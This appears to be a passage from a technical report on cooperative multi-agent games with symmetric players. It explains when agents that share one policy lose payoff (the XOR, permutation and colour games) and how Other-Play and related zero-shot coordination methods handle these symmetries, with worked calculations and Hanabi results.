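With five butlers in a ring and the same rule about neighbours, the game has rotational symmetry but not total symmetry. If two robots hold drink and stand side by side, the group on the far side of the ring gets no drink, and the payoff is 8. If the two stand apart, every group gets both food and drink, and the payoff is 10. Rotating the whole ring never changes the payoff, but exchanging two robots can. With drinks at positions 1 and 3, for example, exchanging robots 2 and 3 puts the drinks next to each other and lowers the payoff from 10 to 8.

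If the designer imposes the rotations, all five robots are in one orbit. Each group still reaches three robots, so the best shared policy is again p = 2 − √2, and the team earns 5 × 1.657, or about 8.28. If the designer imposes only the mirror image that leaves robot 1 in place, robot 2 shares an orbit with robot 5, and robot 3 with robot 4, so there are three orbits. Robots 2 and 5 can then hold drink while the others hold food, and the team earns the full 10.

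Plan calls a game weakly symmetric if all its players are in one orbit, and gives examples from economics. In one, firms are arranged around a circle, and each firm's demand depends on its own price and the average price of its two neighbours. A relabelling of the firms is a symmetry only if it preserves every firm's neighbours. With three firms, all are neighbours, so any two can be swapped. With four, two opposite firms can be swapped because they have the same neighbours, but two adjacent firms can't. With five or more, swapping any two firms changes who competes with whom. Plan found that most useful properties of totally symmetric games, including the existence of a symmetric equilibrium, also hold for weakly symmetric ones.

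As the butler example shows, one can easily overlook a symmetry or assume one that isn't there. Total symmetry is simple to test because, as Tewolde and colleagues observe, a game has it exactly when every exchange of two players is a symmetry. The four butlers have six such exchanges and sixteen outcomes, so the test takes at most 96 comparisons. Finding partial symmetries takes more work. Emmons and colleagues showed in 2021 that a program can do it in time polynomial in the size of the full payoff table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of players. If the game's description lists only the nonzero payoffs, the problem is as hard as deciding whether two networks are the same up to relabelling, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

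### Two robots with private needs

The designer of the butlers knows in advance which robot will stand where, but robots can also differ in ways that arise after the designer has written the program. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, two robots arrive at a resource that only one of them can use, and each chooses to be cautious or aggressive. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it gets the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. Each robot independently has a high or a low need for the resource, with equal probability, and only that robot knows its own need. The resource is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need, and the team payoff is the sum of what the two robots get.

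Once the needs are fixed, the robots may no longer be interchangeable. If robot 1 has high need and robot 2 has low need, the payoff is 6 when only robot 1 is aggressive and 4 when only robot 2 is. But the designer chooses a plan, which states what to do with high need and what to do with low need, before either robot learns its own. At that stage the two robots face the same chances, and exchanging their plans leaves the expected payoff unchanged. Two of the four deterministic plans are enough to show this:

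| | Robot 2: always cautious | Robot 2: aggressive if need is high |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: always cautious** | 5 | 5.25 |
| **Robot 1: aggressive if need is high** | 5.25 | 4 |

Each entry is an average over the four equally likely combinations of needs. When only robot 1 follows the aggressive plan, for example, the resource is worth 4 if both needs are low, 6 if both are high, and 6 if only robot 1 has high need. If only robot 2 has high need, it is worth 5 on average, because both robots then act cautiously. These average 21/4, or 5.25. As with the identical taxis, the team does best if the two players follow different plans. With a shared plan, this can happen only by chance.

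Suppose both robots are aggressive with probability p when their need is high, and always cautious when it is low. There are three cases:

- Both needs are low (probability ¼). The payoff is 4.
- One need is high (probability ½). The robot with high need is aggressive with probability p and gets 6. Otherwise the average is 5, so the payoff is 5 + p.
- Both needs are high (probability ¼). The payoff is 6 unless both are aggressive, which makes it 6(1 − p²).

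The expected payoff is therefore

U(p) = ¼ · 4 + ½(5 + p) + ¼ · 6(1 − p²) = 5 + p/2 − 3p²/2.

The payoff peaks at p = 1/6, where it equals 121/24, or about 5.04. Robots with low need should never be aggressive, because being aggressive with probability q > 0 would change the payoff by −q/2 − 5pq/2 − q², which is a loss for any p.

The plan is an equilibrium, as the theorem requires. If a robot has high need and the other follows the plan, being aggressive earns the team 6 − 3p and being cautious earns 5.5. These are equal at p = 1/6. If its need is low, being aggressive earns 4 − 2p, about 3.67, and being cautious earns 4.5 + p/2, about 4.58. (Emmons and colleagues print 4 − 3p for the aggressive choice, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

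Their value for the shared plan, 77/18 (about 4.28), is also wrong. Two robots that are always cautious already earn 5, so the best shared plan can't earn less. When both robots are cautious, the printed sum always uses 4 as the value of the resource, but the resource is worth 5 on average when one robot has high need and 6 when both do. Correcting those two cases gives 121/24.

The asymmetric plan in which only one robot is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, earns 5.25. If the robots could see each other's needs, the team would earn 5.5, because the resource would go to a robot with high need whenever there was one. Private information therefore lowers the team's payoff by 0.25, and having to share a plan lowers it by about another 0.21. The best shared plan improves on constant caution by only 0.04.

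The same approach works for starting positions. Emmons and colleagues describe taxis in a town with a residential area on one side and a business area on the other. Real taxis can't start from the same spot, but the game is still symmetric if each taxi has the same probability as the others of starting from any given place.

The two robots are interchangeable only if they have the same chance of high need. Suppose robot 1 has high need 90% of the time and robot 2 only 10% of the time. If robot 1 is aggressive when its need is high and robot 2 is always cautious, the team earns 5.81. If they exchange plans, it earns 5.01. Because the exchange changes the payoff, each robot is its own orbit, and the theorem no longer guarantees that a local optimum among shared plans is an equilibrium.

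## Teams that must split up: when identical policies cannot coordinate

By sharing a policy, the identical taxis lost a quarter of the best payoff (1.5 instead of 2), and the two robots with private needs lost about 4% (5.04 instead of 5.25). Other teams lose nearly everything, and some lose almost nothing. The size of the loss depends largely on what the team earns when it narrowly misses the right split, and on whether anything distinguishes the agents.

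### The XOR game

*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies the smallest team that must split up. In its XOR ("exclusive or") game, two agents each choose one of two actions, and the payoff is 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they match. Each payoff is 1 less than in the game of the identical taxis.

Fu and colleagues use the same calculation as for the taxis to prove that a shared policy cannot reach the optimum. If both agents pick action 0 with probability α, the expected payoff is 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. Two separate policies can earn 1 if one agent always picks 0 and the other always picks 1.

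Training must also find such a pair. Fu and colleagues rely on an earlier result about stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which takes small, noisy steps. Under mild assumptions, this method doesn't get stuck at saddle points, which are maxima in some directions and minima in others, and ends at a local optimum. Fu and colleagues then argue that any pair of policies earning less than 1 has a better pair nearby, so only the two perfect splits are local optima.

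Suppose the agents pick action 0 with probabilities ½ + s and ½ + t. The payoff is then ½ − 2st, one less than for the taxis. Its slope is −2t in s and −2s in t. If each agent follows its own slope, the agents drift apart, because the difference s − t grows at a rate of twice its current size while the sum s + t shrinks at the same relative rate. If training starts at s = 0.02 and t = 0.01, then by the time the difference has grown a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1, the sum has shrunk from 0.03 to 0.0003. At that point one agent always picks 0 and the other always picks 1.

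With a shared policy the difference is zero and stays zero, so as the sum shrinks, both agents converge to choosing each action with probability one half. Two separate policies that started exactly equal would also converge there if their training steps had no noise.

Some training methods have trouble with these games even when agents have separate policies. In value decomposition, a program learns scores for each agent's own actions, and the best joint action must consist of each agent's highest-scoring action. Fu and colleagues prove that no such scores can represent the payoffs of the XOR game. If agent 1 has a higher score for action 0 than for action 1, then agent 1 must pick 0 in every best joint action, yet the team also earns 1 when agent 1 picks 1 and its partner picks 0. If both agents' scores are tied, all four joint actions would have to be equally good, but only two are best.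 The proof holds whether or not the agents share their networks, but it only concerns what the scores can represent. A team with inaccurate scores may still settle on one of the two good outcomes.

### A loss that grows exponentially

Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extend the XOR game to any even number of agents, n. The payoff is 1 if the first n/2 agents all choose 0 and the others all choose 1, or the reverse. Every other outcome pays 0. If all agents choose 0 with probability θ, each of the two good outcomes has probability θ^(n/2) · (1 − θ)^(n/2), and the expected payoff is

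U(θ) = 2[θ(1 − θ)]^(n/2).

The product θ(1 − θ) is largest at θ = ½, where it equals ¼, so the best shared policy is a fair coin flip. It earns 2 · (¼)^(n/2) = 2/2ⁿ, while separate policies can earn 1. Two agents with a shared policy earn 0.5, as in the XOR game, and each additional pair of agents divides the payoff by four. Ten agents earn about 0.002 and twenty earn about 0.000002.

Learning would also be hard in this game. Ten agents that toss fair coins get a positive payoff once in 512 attempts on average, and twenty agents once in 524,288.

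The game is not totally symmetric. With ten agents, swapping agents 1 and 10 turns the good outcome 0000011111 into 1000011110, which has zero payoff. But swapping two agents in the same half, or swapping the two halves, leaves the payoffs unchanged, so all ten agents are in one orbit and the theorem applies. It is an equilibrium for every agent to toss a fair coin, because whichever action one agent takes, the other nine coins all land the right way with probability 1/512.

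*Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games* (Chen, Li and Zhang, 2022) rewards only one of the two splits in this example. The halves are then not interchangeable, and the guarantee fails. The fair coin is still the best shared policy, with a payoff of 1/1024 for ten agents, but any agent in the first half can double the payoff by always choosing 0.

The loss from sharing a policy can be exponential even when the team doesn't have to split into fixed halves. In the permutation game of Fu and colleagues, which is totally symmetric, n agents each choose one of n actions, and the payoff is 1 if all the choices differ. A shared policy's expected payoff is n! times the product of its n action probabilities, which is largest when each probability is 1/n. Four agents then succeed in 24 of 256 equally likely cases, or 9.4% of the time, and ten agents succeed about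 0.036% of the time.

### Three payoff rules for the same task

Zhong and colleagues describe their example as an extreme case. Two milder payoff rules show how much of the loss comes from the rule. Under one of them, any even split pays 1, no matter which agents are on which side. Under the other, the payoff is 1 minus the relative imbalance, which is the difference between the number of agents choosing 0 and the number choosing 1, divided by n. Ten agents who split six to four would then earn 0.8. With two agents, all the rules reduce to the XOR game. For any even n, separate policies earn 1 under each rule and the best shared policy is the fair coin, but the coin's payoff varies enormously:

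| Agents | Only the fixed split pays | Any even split pays | 1 minus the relative imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.246 | 0.754 |
| 100 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.080 | 0.920 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 × 10⁻³⁰¹ | 0.025 | 0.975 |

For ten agents, 252 of the 1,024 equally likely outcomes are even splits, which gives 0.246. The average relative imbalance of ten coin tosses is also 0.246, so the payoff in the last column is 0.754. (For an even number of fair tosses, the average relative imbalance always equals the probability of an even split.)

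With 100 agents, the two sides differ by about 8 agents on average. If only an exact split earns a reward, the team nearly always fails. If the payoff instead falls by the imbalance as a fraction of the team, the average loss is only about 0.08. For n agents this loss is roughly 0.8/√n, so a team a hundred times larger loses a tenth as much.

### Very large teams

Theorists who study large populations often use a mean-field model, in which each agent responds to the population's distribution rather than to individuals. Losses of order 1/√n appear throughout this literature. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) proves, under continuity assumptions, that a policy's value in a team of N identical agents differs from its value in an infinite population by at most C/√N, where C doesn't depend on N. The game with the imbalance rule behaves the same way. In an infinite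 population, fair coins split the agents exactly in half and the payoff is 1.

That theorem compares one policy in two populations, not shared policies with separate ones. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *On the Near-Optimality of Local Policies in Large Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove another bound of order 1/√N, for agents who see only their own state and predict the population's. But their model gives every agent the same policy from the start, so the bound measures the loss from limited information, not the loss from sharing a policy.

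Sanjari, Saldi and Yüksel (2024), in *Optimality of Symmetric Independent Policies under Decentralized Mean-Field Information Sharing*, allow the agents to have different policies. They begin with an example in which sharing a policy is worse. Two agents start in state 1, and each chooses whether to be in state 0 or state 1 at the next step. At each step the team's cost is 0.5 if the agents are in the same state and 0 otherwise, so the first step always costs 0.5. If one agent moves and the other stays, the total remains 0.5. The best shared policy is for each agent to flip a fair coin, which brings the expected total to 0.75. This is the XOR game with costs instead of payoffs.

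They then prove that the loss from sharing a policy vanishes in an infinite population. Their proof uses exchangeable joint policies, in which relabelling the agents doesn't change the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose a dispatcher tosses one coin and sends Auto home and Mobile to work if it lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. Neither taxi has a special role, yet they always make different trips. The dispatcher's rule is exchangeable, but it is not a shared policy in the sense of this report, because the taxis' choices depend on each other.

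Sanjari and colleagues show that a finite team always has an optimal joint policy that is exchangeable. Averaging any optimal joint policy over all relabellings of the agents produces one. For infinitely many agents, de Finetti's theorem implies that every exchangeable policy is a mixture of policies under which all agents act independently and alike. Sharing one policy therefore does not lower the best payoff an infinite team can achieve, and lowers it only slightly for a large finite team.

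The evenly split teams above give a sense of why. Suppose a dispatcher picks at random which half of the team chooses 0. The probability that a given teammate chooses the opposite action from an agent is 1 in a team of two, 5/9 in a team of ten, and 50/99 in a team of 100. With independent coin tosses, it is 1/2. A perfect split therefore requires less dependence between any two agents as the team grows.

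These theorems require the cost to change continuously with the population's distribution, and two of the three payoff rules don't meet this condition. Under the fixed split, the payoff depends on which agents choose 0, which the distribution doesn't show. Under the rule that rewards any exact split, the payoff drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the share choosing 0 moves away from one half. An infinite population tossing fair coins would get a payoff of 1 under this rule, while a finite team's payoff falls towards 0 as the team grows, so the limit would predict the payoffs of real teams very poorly.

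In some teams, agents lose nothing by sharing a policy, however many of them there are. *Optimal Policies for Convex Symmetric Stochastic Dynamic Teams and their Mean-field Limit* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2019) proves that optimal policies are symmetric in a class of convex teams. For example, suppose two pumps can each run at any level between 0 and 1, and the penalty is the squared difference between their combined output and 1. The penalty is zero when one pump runs at full power and the other is off, and also when both run at half power. Convexity means that the average of two equally good plans is at least as good as either of them. In the XOR game, no action lies halfway between 0 and 1. Tossing a coin to choose an action does not produce such an average, because each agent still takes one action or the other.

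### When exactly one robot must differ

A team that finds it hard to split up may do better by not trying. In an example by Emmons and colleagues, ten robots each choose a, b or c. If all of them choose a, the payoff is 1. If one chooses b and the other nine choose c, the payoff is 1 + ε. Every other outcome has a payoff of 0.

Suppose the robots share a policy that never chooses a and chooses b with probability p. Exactly one of them chooses b with probability 10p(1 − p)⁹, which is largest at p = 1/10, where it equals 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. The expected payoff from trying for the better outcome is therefore at most 0.387(1 + ε), which exceeds 1 only if ε is greater than 1/0.9⁹ − 1, or about 1.58. If ε is smaller, the robots should all choose a.

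Mixing a with the other actions doesn't help either. If the robots choose a with probability α and otherwise divide their choices between b and c in the best proportion, the payoff is

α¹⁰ + 0.387(1 + ε)(1 − α)¹⁰.

This curve sags in the middle, so its highest point is at α = 0 or α = 1.

Emmons and colleagues add that the simple policy, "always a", is stable even if several robots make small changes at once, in different ways. Learning may still miss it. Suppose ε is 0.1 and each robot starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3. A robot that chooses a is rewarded only if the nine others also choose a, which happens with probability (1/3)⁹. A robot that chooses c is rewarded if one of the others chooses b and eight choose c, which is nine times as likely and gives a payoff of 1.1. The expected payoff of c is therefore 9.9 times that of a, so a team that improves its policy in small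 steps moves away from a. It ends up choosing b with probability 0.1 and c with probability 0.9, for an expected payoff of 0.43. This policy is a symmetric local optimum, so by the theorem no robot can do better by changing its policy alone, but "always a" would earn more than twice as much.

Picking out one robot gets only slightly harder as the team grows. With n robots, the best shared policy succeeds with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, which falls towards 1/e, or about 0.368. The bonus needed to justify the attempt rises towards e − 1, or about 1.72.

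### What can break the tie

The team can avoid these losses if something makes its members behave differently in a coordinated way. Communication alone may not be enough. In 1980, the computer scientist Dana Angluin studied this problem in networks of anonymous processors, which are identical computers without names. If such processors form a ring and all run the same deterministic program, no choice of program can guarantee that they will agree on a single leader.

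Suppose the processors work in step and all start in the same state. At every step, they send the same messages, receive the same messages and move to the same next state. If one processor ever declares itself the leader, all of them do so at the same moment. Two identical taxis that talk by radio have the same difficulty. Both announce that they are driving home, notice the clash, and switch to driving to work.

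**Private random bits with communication.** Random draws can break the symmetry between agents with identical policies. In the XOR game, each agent draws a random bit and sends it to the other. If the bits differ, each agent takes the action that matches its own bit. Otherwise, they draw again. The agents are still tied after k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, and they can then toss coins as before. The expected payoff is 1 − 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, which is 0.75 after one round and 0.98 after five.

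Ten agents can each draw a random 20-bit number and send it to all the others. The chance that at least two of the numbers match is about 1 in 23,000. If all the numbers differ, the five agents with the lowest numbers choose 0 and the other five choose 1. In the ten-robot game, the robot with the lowest number chooses b.

Neither randomness nor communication is enough on its own. Agents that follow a mixed strategy already have private randomness, but they can't react to each other's draws. A public coin doesn't help either, because both agents see the same result. The coin only selects which shared policy they follow, and an average over shared policies can't be better than the best of them.

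Random numbers don't solve the fixed-split game either. They let ten agents divide into two groups of five, but the agents don't know which five belong together. All 252 ways of choosing the group are equally likely and only two of them give a payoff of 1, so the team's expected payoff is 2/252, or about 0.008. This is about four times the expected payoff with independent coins.

**Identity numbers.** If the ten agents in the fixed-split game are numbered 1 to 10 and each can read its own number, all ten can run the rule "choose 0 if your number is at most 5, otherwise choose 1" and earn the full payoff. The shared program can contain a different rule for each number, so it can do whatever separate policies can. Fu and colleagues give such numbers to trained networks as inputs, and a later section covers how well those networks perform.

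The numbers have to correspond to roles that everyone knows. Two taxis with the serial numbers 4711 and 4713 would both go home under the rule "odd numbers drive home". They could compare their numbers by radio and send the lower one home, but this again requires communication.

A label shared by several agents may not help either. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Global Parameter-sharing in Physically Heterogeneous Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider two groups of N agents with different sets of actions. The payoff is 1 only if agent 1 in each group takes action 1, agent 2 takes action 2, and so on. They conclude that sharing a policy leads to an exponential loss and that giving each group its own policy, through a filter on the available actions, removes it. But the agents that must act differently are in the same group, so with three agents per group and a separate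 policy for each group, the best expected payoff is still (1/3)⁶, or about 0.001. The members of a group need individual numbers or something else that distinguishes them.

**Different observations.** An agent's position can distinguish it from the others, just as a number can. Chen and colleagues define a class of games in which agents have interchangeable roles and each agent sees the whole situation from its own point of view. In one of their examples, agents have to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. Each agent observes its own position and velocity and the others' relative positions, so one shared policy can send agents in different places to different landmarks. They state that in this class, the best shared policy is as good as the best separate policies.

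Their definition does not require agents to be in different states whenever they have to act differently, but this result needs that condition. The two agents in Sanjari and colleagues' example start in the same state. If each agent observes its own state first and the other agent's state second, the game satisfies the definition, but the agents observe exactly the same thing, and sharing a policy raises the cost from 0.5 to 0.75. If the landmark game starts from random positions, two agents will almost never be in the same place, so the missing condition probably matters little there. It matters for copies of a program that start with identical inputs, although such copies can sometimes use their own past actions to break the tie if they play repeatedly.

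**Acting in sequence.** Fu and colleagues also consider policies in which each agent sees what earlier agents have chosen. In the XOR game, both agents can run a program that tosses a coin if nobody has chosen yet and otherwise takes the remaining action. The payoff is always 1. In the permutation game, each agent picks at random from the actions that nobody has taken, and the team always succeeds.

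A sequential policy can also produce every good outcome, while separate policies trained by gradient steps settle on one. In an experiment with four agents and four actions, Fu and colleagues found that separate policies always ended at just one of the 24 successful combinations, while sequential policies learned to produce all 24. They suggest that this variety could help when agents have to adapt or work with people.

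To act in sequence, agents need a reliable way to see each other's choices and a way to decide who goes first. Fu and colleagues assign the order from outside and note that this goes beyond the usual setting in which agents act independently. A small difference in timing might be enough for two taxis, since the one that sets off later can see where the other is going, but the tie remains if both set off at exactly the same moment.

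## The colour game: when the options have no common names

Agents in the XOR game fail because identical policies cannot reliably make them act differently. Agents can also fail when they must all act the same way, if several actions are equally good. Tewolde and colleagues illustrate this with two players who each pick a colour without consulting the other. If both pick yellow, both pick blue or both pick green, each gets 12. If both pick red, each gets 10. If they pick different colours, both get 0.

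With a shared policy that picks the colours with probabilities y, b, g and r, the expected payoff is

U = 12(y² + b² + g²) + 10r².

"Always yellow" earns 12, the most any policy can earn, so two players who train together can settle on yellow. They could equally well settle on blue or green.

Suppose that two companies each train a pair of robots, and a robot from one company meets a robot from the other. Each robot plays perfectly with its own partner. But if each training run settles on one of the three best colours at random, the two robots agree only a third of the time and earn 4 on average. The theorem about local optima doesn't rule this out, because it concerns a player whose partners follow the same policy.

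| Policy | With its own partner | With a robot from another company that used the same method |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed colour out of yellow, blue and green | 12 | 4 |
| Yellow, blue or green at random | 4 | 4 |
| Always red | 10 | 10 |

If the players have no common names for yellow, blue and green, nothing distinguishes these colours, since their payoffs are the same. A policy then has to give all three the same probability. If m is their combined probability, the expected payoff is

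U(m) = 4m² + 10(1 − m)².

The expected payoff is 4 when the policy never chooses red (m = 1), falls to about 2.86 at m = 5/7, and rises to 10 when it always chooses red (m = 0). The best policy is therefore "always red", although red has the lowest payoff for matching. This would hold for any red payoff above 4, which is a third of the payoff of 12 for matching on another colour.

Red is a good choice only if the other player reasons the same way. A robot that has learned "always yellow" never picks red, so a partner who picks red gets no payoff.

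The argument also seems to depend on the three payoffs being exactly equal. If they were 11.9, 12 and 12.1, both players could pick the colour worth 12.1. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economist Eric van Damme's argument that even slight uncertainty about such payoffs may be reason enough for both players to pick red.

### Symmetries of actions and symmetries of players

The colour game has two kinds of symmetry. Exchanging the players leaves the payoffs unchanged, as in the taxi game. The second kind is a symmetry of actions: relabelling the three best colours in the same way for both players, for example by exchanging yellow and blue, also leaves the payoffs unchanged.

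The symmetry of actions lowers the best payoff from 12 to 10. The symmetry of players does not lower it further, because two players with the same policy can both pick yellow. A common name for one of the colours would help the players, but identity numbers would not.

Even the identity numbers from the previous section work only if the actions have common names. In the XOR game, the rule "agent 1 takes action 0 and agent 2 takes action 1" fails half the time if each agent numbers the actions independently at random.

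The random-switch proof by Emmons and colleagues also works, with one change, for relabellings that apply to all players alike, as in the colour game. Suppose a policy treats yellow, blue and green alike, and one player could gain by switching to yellow. By symmetry, that player would gain the same amount from blue or green. So all players can switch, with a small probability, to one of the three colours at random. The new policy still treats the three colours alike, and it raises the payoff if the probability is small enough. A local optimum among policies that respect these symmetries is therefore an equilibrium. "Always red" is one example, and choosing at random among the other three colours is another. The random choice is an equilibrium because, if one player makes it, the other gets 4 from any of the three colours and 0 from red.

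### How repeated play creates names

Players who meet repeatedly can do better. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) studies repeated coordination games whose players have identical preferences. Its theory uses *attainable* strategies, which at every point respect whatever symmetries remain in the game. In the first round of the colour game, an attainable strategy has to treat yellow, blue and green alike. After that round, the players can name colours by what happened. If both picked yellow, it becomes "the colour we matched on", and both can pick it again. If one picked yellow and the other blue, those colours become "mine" and "yours".

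Tewolde and colleagues describe a symmetric rule that uses these names. In the first round, each player picks yellow, blue or green at random. After a match, both repeat their choice. After a mismatch, each player keeps its own colour with probability ½ and otherwise copies the other player's last colour. They then match if one keeps and the other copies, which happens half the time, and mismatch again if both keep or both copy.

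The first round fails with probability 2/3. After a failure, the number of further failures averages one, because each new attempt succeeds with probability ½. The players therefore lose

2/3 × (1 + 1) = 4/3

rounds on average, or 16 points, and then earn 12 in every round. If they instead picked at random until they matched, they would lose two rounds. The advantage grows with the number of colours. With a hundred equally good colours, picking at random loses 99 rounds on average, and keeping or copying loses 1.98.

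With exactly three colours, an even better rule is that after a mismatch, both players pick the colour that neither of them picked. If they chose yellow and blue in the first round, both pick green in the second and match for certain. The average loss is then only 2/3 of a round, or 8 points.

Whether red is a good choice therefore depends on how many rounds the players expect to play. Over T rounds, "always red" earns 10T, while the rule that uses the unpicked colour earns 12T − 8. The two are equal at four rounds, and red earns less in longer games. If the players keep or copy instead, they need at least eight rounds to beat red. In a long game it is worth giving up some payoff at the start to create a common name for an option. Haller and Crawford give examples in which players sometimes use dominated strategies (ones that do worse than some alternative whatever the partner does) in early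 rounds, hoping to set a useful precedent.

The players still have to follow the same rule. If one switches to the unpicked colour after a mismatch and the other keeps their own colour or copies their partner's, they always mismatch again in the second round. Goyal and Janssen examined Haller and Crawford's work as part of the broader question of how far learning by perfectly rational players can ensure coordination.

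### Other-Play

A team that learns by trial and reward needs a different training method to respect the symmetries. In self-play, the usual method, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, and nothing discourages an arbitrary choice such as "always yellow". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, asked what method several AI designers should use if their agents will have to work together without any chance to coordinate beforehand, a problem called zero-shot coordination.

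Other-Play pairs a policy x with randomly relabelled versions of itself, φ(x), where φ is a relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. It selects the policy with the highest average payoff over all such relabellings. In the colour game, relabelling turns "always yellow" into "always yellow", "always blue" or "always green", each a third of the time, so "always yellow" scores 4. "Always red" stays the same under every relabelling, so it scores 10.

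The designer gives each agent its own random relabelling of the game at the start of each training episode and otherwise trains as usual. Hu and colleagues proved that a policy's Other-Play score equals the payoff when both players use the average of all its relabelled versions. For "always yellow", this average is the random choice among the three colours.

Hu and colleagues first tried Other-Play on a game with ten levers. Players who pull the same lever earn 0.9 if it is one particular lever and 1 if it is any of the other nine. Agents trained by self-play earned 1 with their own partner but failed with agents from other runs. Agents trained by Other-Play all chose the 0.9 lever, so they earned 0.9 with any partner.

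Hu and colleagues then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to play the cards of each colour in order. They can give a limited number of hints, and can agree that a hint has a hidden meaning. The rules treat the five colours alike, so Hu and colleagues used permutations of the colours as the relabellings. They trained twelve agents with each method, using three random starts for each of four network designs, and had every agent play with every other agent trained by the same method. In the table, SAD (Simplified Action Decoder) was the leading learning method for Hanabi at the time, and the extra task is to predict which cards in one's own hand are playable.

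| Training method | Average score with its own partner | Average score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with the extra task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents trained by self-play had developed conventions that their new partners misread. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play had almost no effect on an agent's scores with its own partner but greatly improved its scores with new partners.

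Twenty members of a board game club also played two games each, one with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The group was small and included no experts, so this is only weak evidence about human partners in general.

Some private conventions survived Other-Play. One agent trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all five colours alike, so relabelling the colours cannot remove it.

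### When several policies respect the symmetries

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is a general problem. Hu and colleagues had argued that Other-Play is the best method designers can agree on if they share no names for actions, but their argument assumed that only one policy has the highest Other-Play score.

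Treutlein and colleagues first defined the setting precisely. Each designer receives a copy of the game with its own random labels, trains a team on it and keeps one member. The members they keep then play the original game together. All designers receive the same payoff, and each designer's strategy is a learning algorithm.

Their counterexample is a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players receive 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't, and both see what happened in the first round. No policy can do better than chance in the first round, so the average payoff there is 0. After a match, the players can earn 1 in the second round if both repeat their choice or both switch to the other lever. After a mismatch, they randomise again and earn 0 on average. Both policies therefore earn an average total of 0.5 and are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player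 repeats and the other switches, every match is followed by a mismatch, and the average total is −0.5. In experiments, separate runs of Other-Play learned the two policies about equally often.

To fix this, Treutlein and colleagues had each designer train several policies, give each a number with the same fixed random function, and keep the one with the highest number. The function does not depend on labels, so designers who work separately tend to choose the same policy. Treutlein and colleagues proved that an idealised version of this method is optimal in their formal game. But they considered it a poor solution, because agreeing on an arbitrary random function is the kind of prior coordination that the original problem was meant to rule out. They proposed that designers be allowed to agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on code, parameters or random seeds. They acknowledge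 that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested how much such details matter. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for Yokai, another cooperative game, varying features such as network type and learning rate schedule. Eleven versions learned to play well enough to compare. Agents of the same version trained from different random starts averaged 4.89 together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This suggests that tests with different random starts, which are standard in this research, are a fair substitute for tests across versions. But one group wrote all the versions and tested only one method on one game, so differences between real companies could be larger.

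### Later methods

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves but 17.36 with separately trained partners. The paper introduces a method that trains an agent to interpret its partners' past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, such as one that acts at random. A hint then conveys only the information that follows from the rules. Agents trained this way had a much smaller gap between the two kinds of score.

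Other-Play also requires the designer to know the game's symmetries. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) present a method that doesn't. Many training methods add a small bonus for entropy, a measure of how random a policy is. Forkel and colleagues proved that if the bonus is large enough, an idealised version of training always ends at the same policy, wherever it starts, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. Because the large bonus makes the policy too random, they then replace it with one that always takes the original policy's most probable action. When they used a standard learning method with a large bonus, separately trained Hanabi agents scored higher together than those trained with any earlier specialised method.

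Training need not reach the best policy that respects the symmetries, as the colour game shows. With a very large bonus, both players pick nearly at random. Against such a partner, yellow earns about 12/4 = 3 and red about 10/4 = 2.5, so the policy favours yellow, blue and green. Taking the most probable action then gives an expected payoff of 4 instead of 10. The method does find the right answer, however, in a game that Forkel and colleagues use as an example. Two of its three actions pay 2 if the players match on one of them and −2 if one player takes each, and the payoff is 1 if either player takes the third action. Against a random partner, the third action earns 1 and the others earn 1/3. The third action pays 1 whatever the partner does, whereas red pays only if the partner also picks it.

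All these methods discourage arbitrary choices, which is not enough if there is no fallback like red. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) tested two agents that had to choose the same card out of five interchangeable ones. Before choosing, the agents spend seven steps pointing at cards, but neither observes the other's pointing. Other-Play agents matched no more often than chance (20%), even with the partner they had trained with. Benintendi and colleagues then let each agent see which parts of the image its partner's network was attending to, and trained the agents to attend to the same objects. With this change, separately trained agents matched 82% of the time.

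This resembles the repeated colour game, where the players' behaviour gives the options names. If the agents could see each other's pointing and followed the keep-or-copy rule, they would fail to match with probability only 4/5 × (1/2)⁷, or about 0.6%. The agents that learned to use attention therefore still do far worse than a simple rule could with similar information.

### When the options do have names

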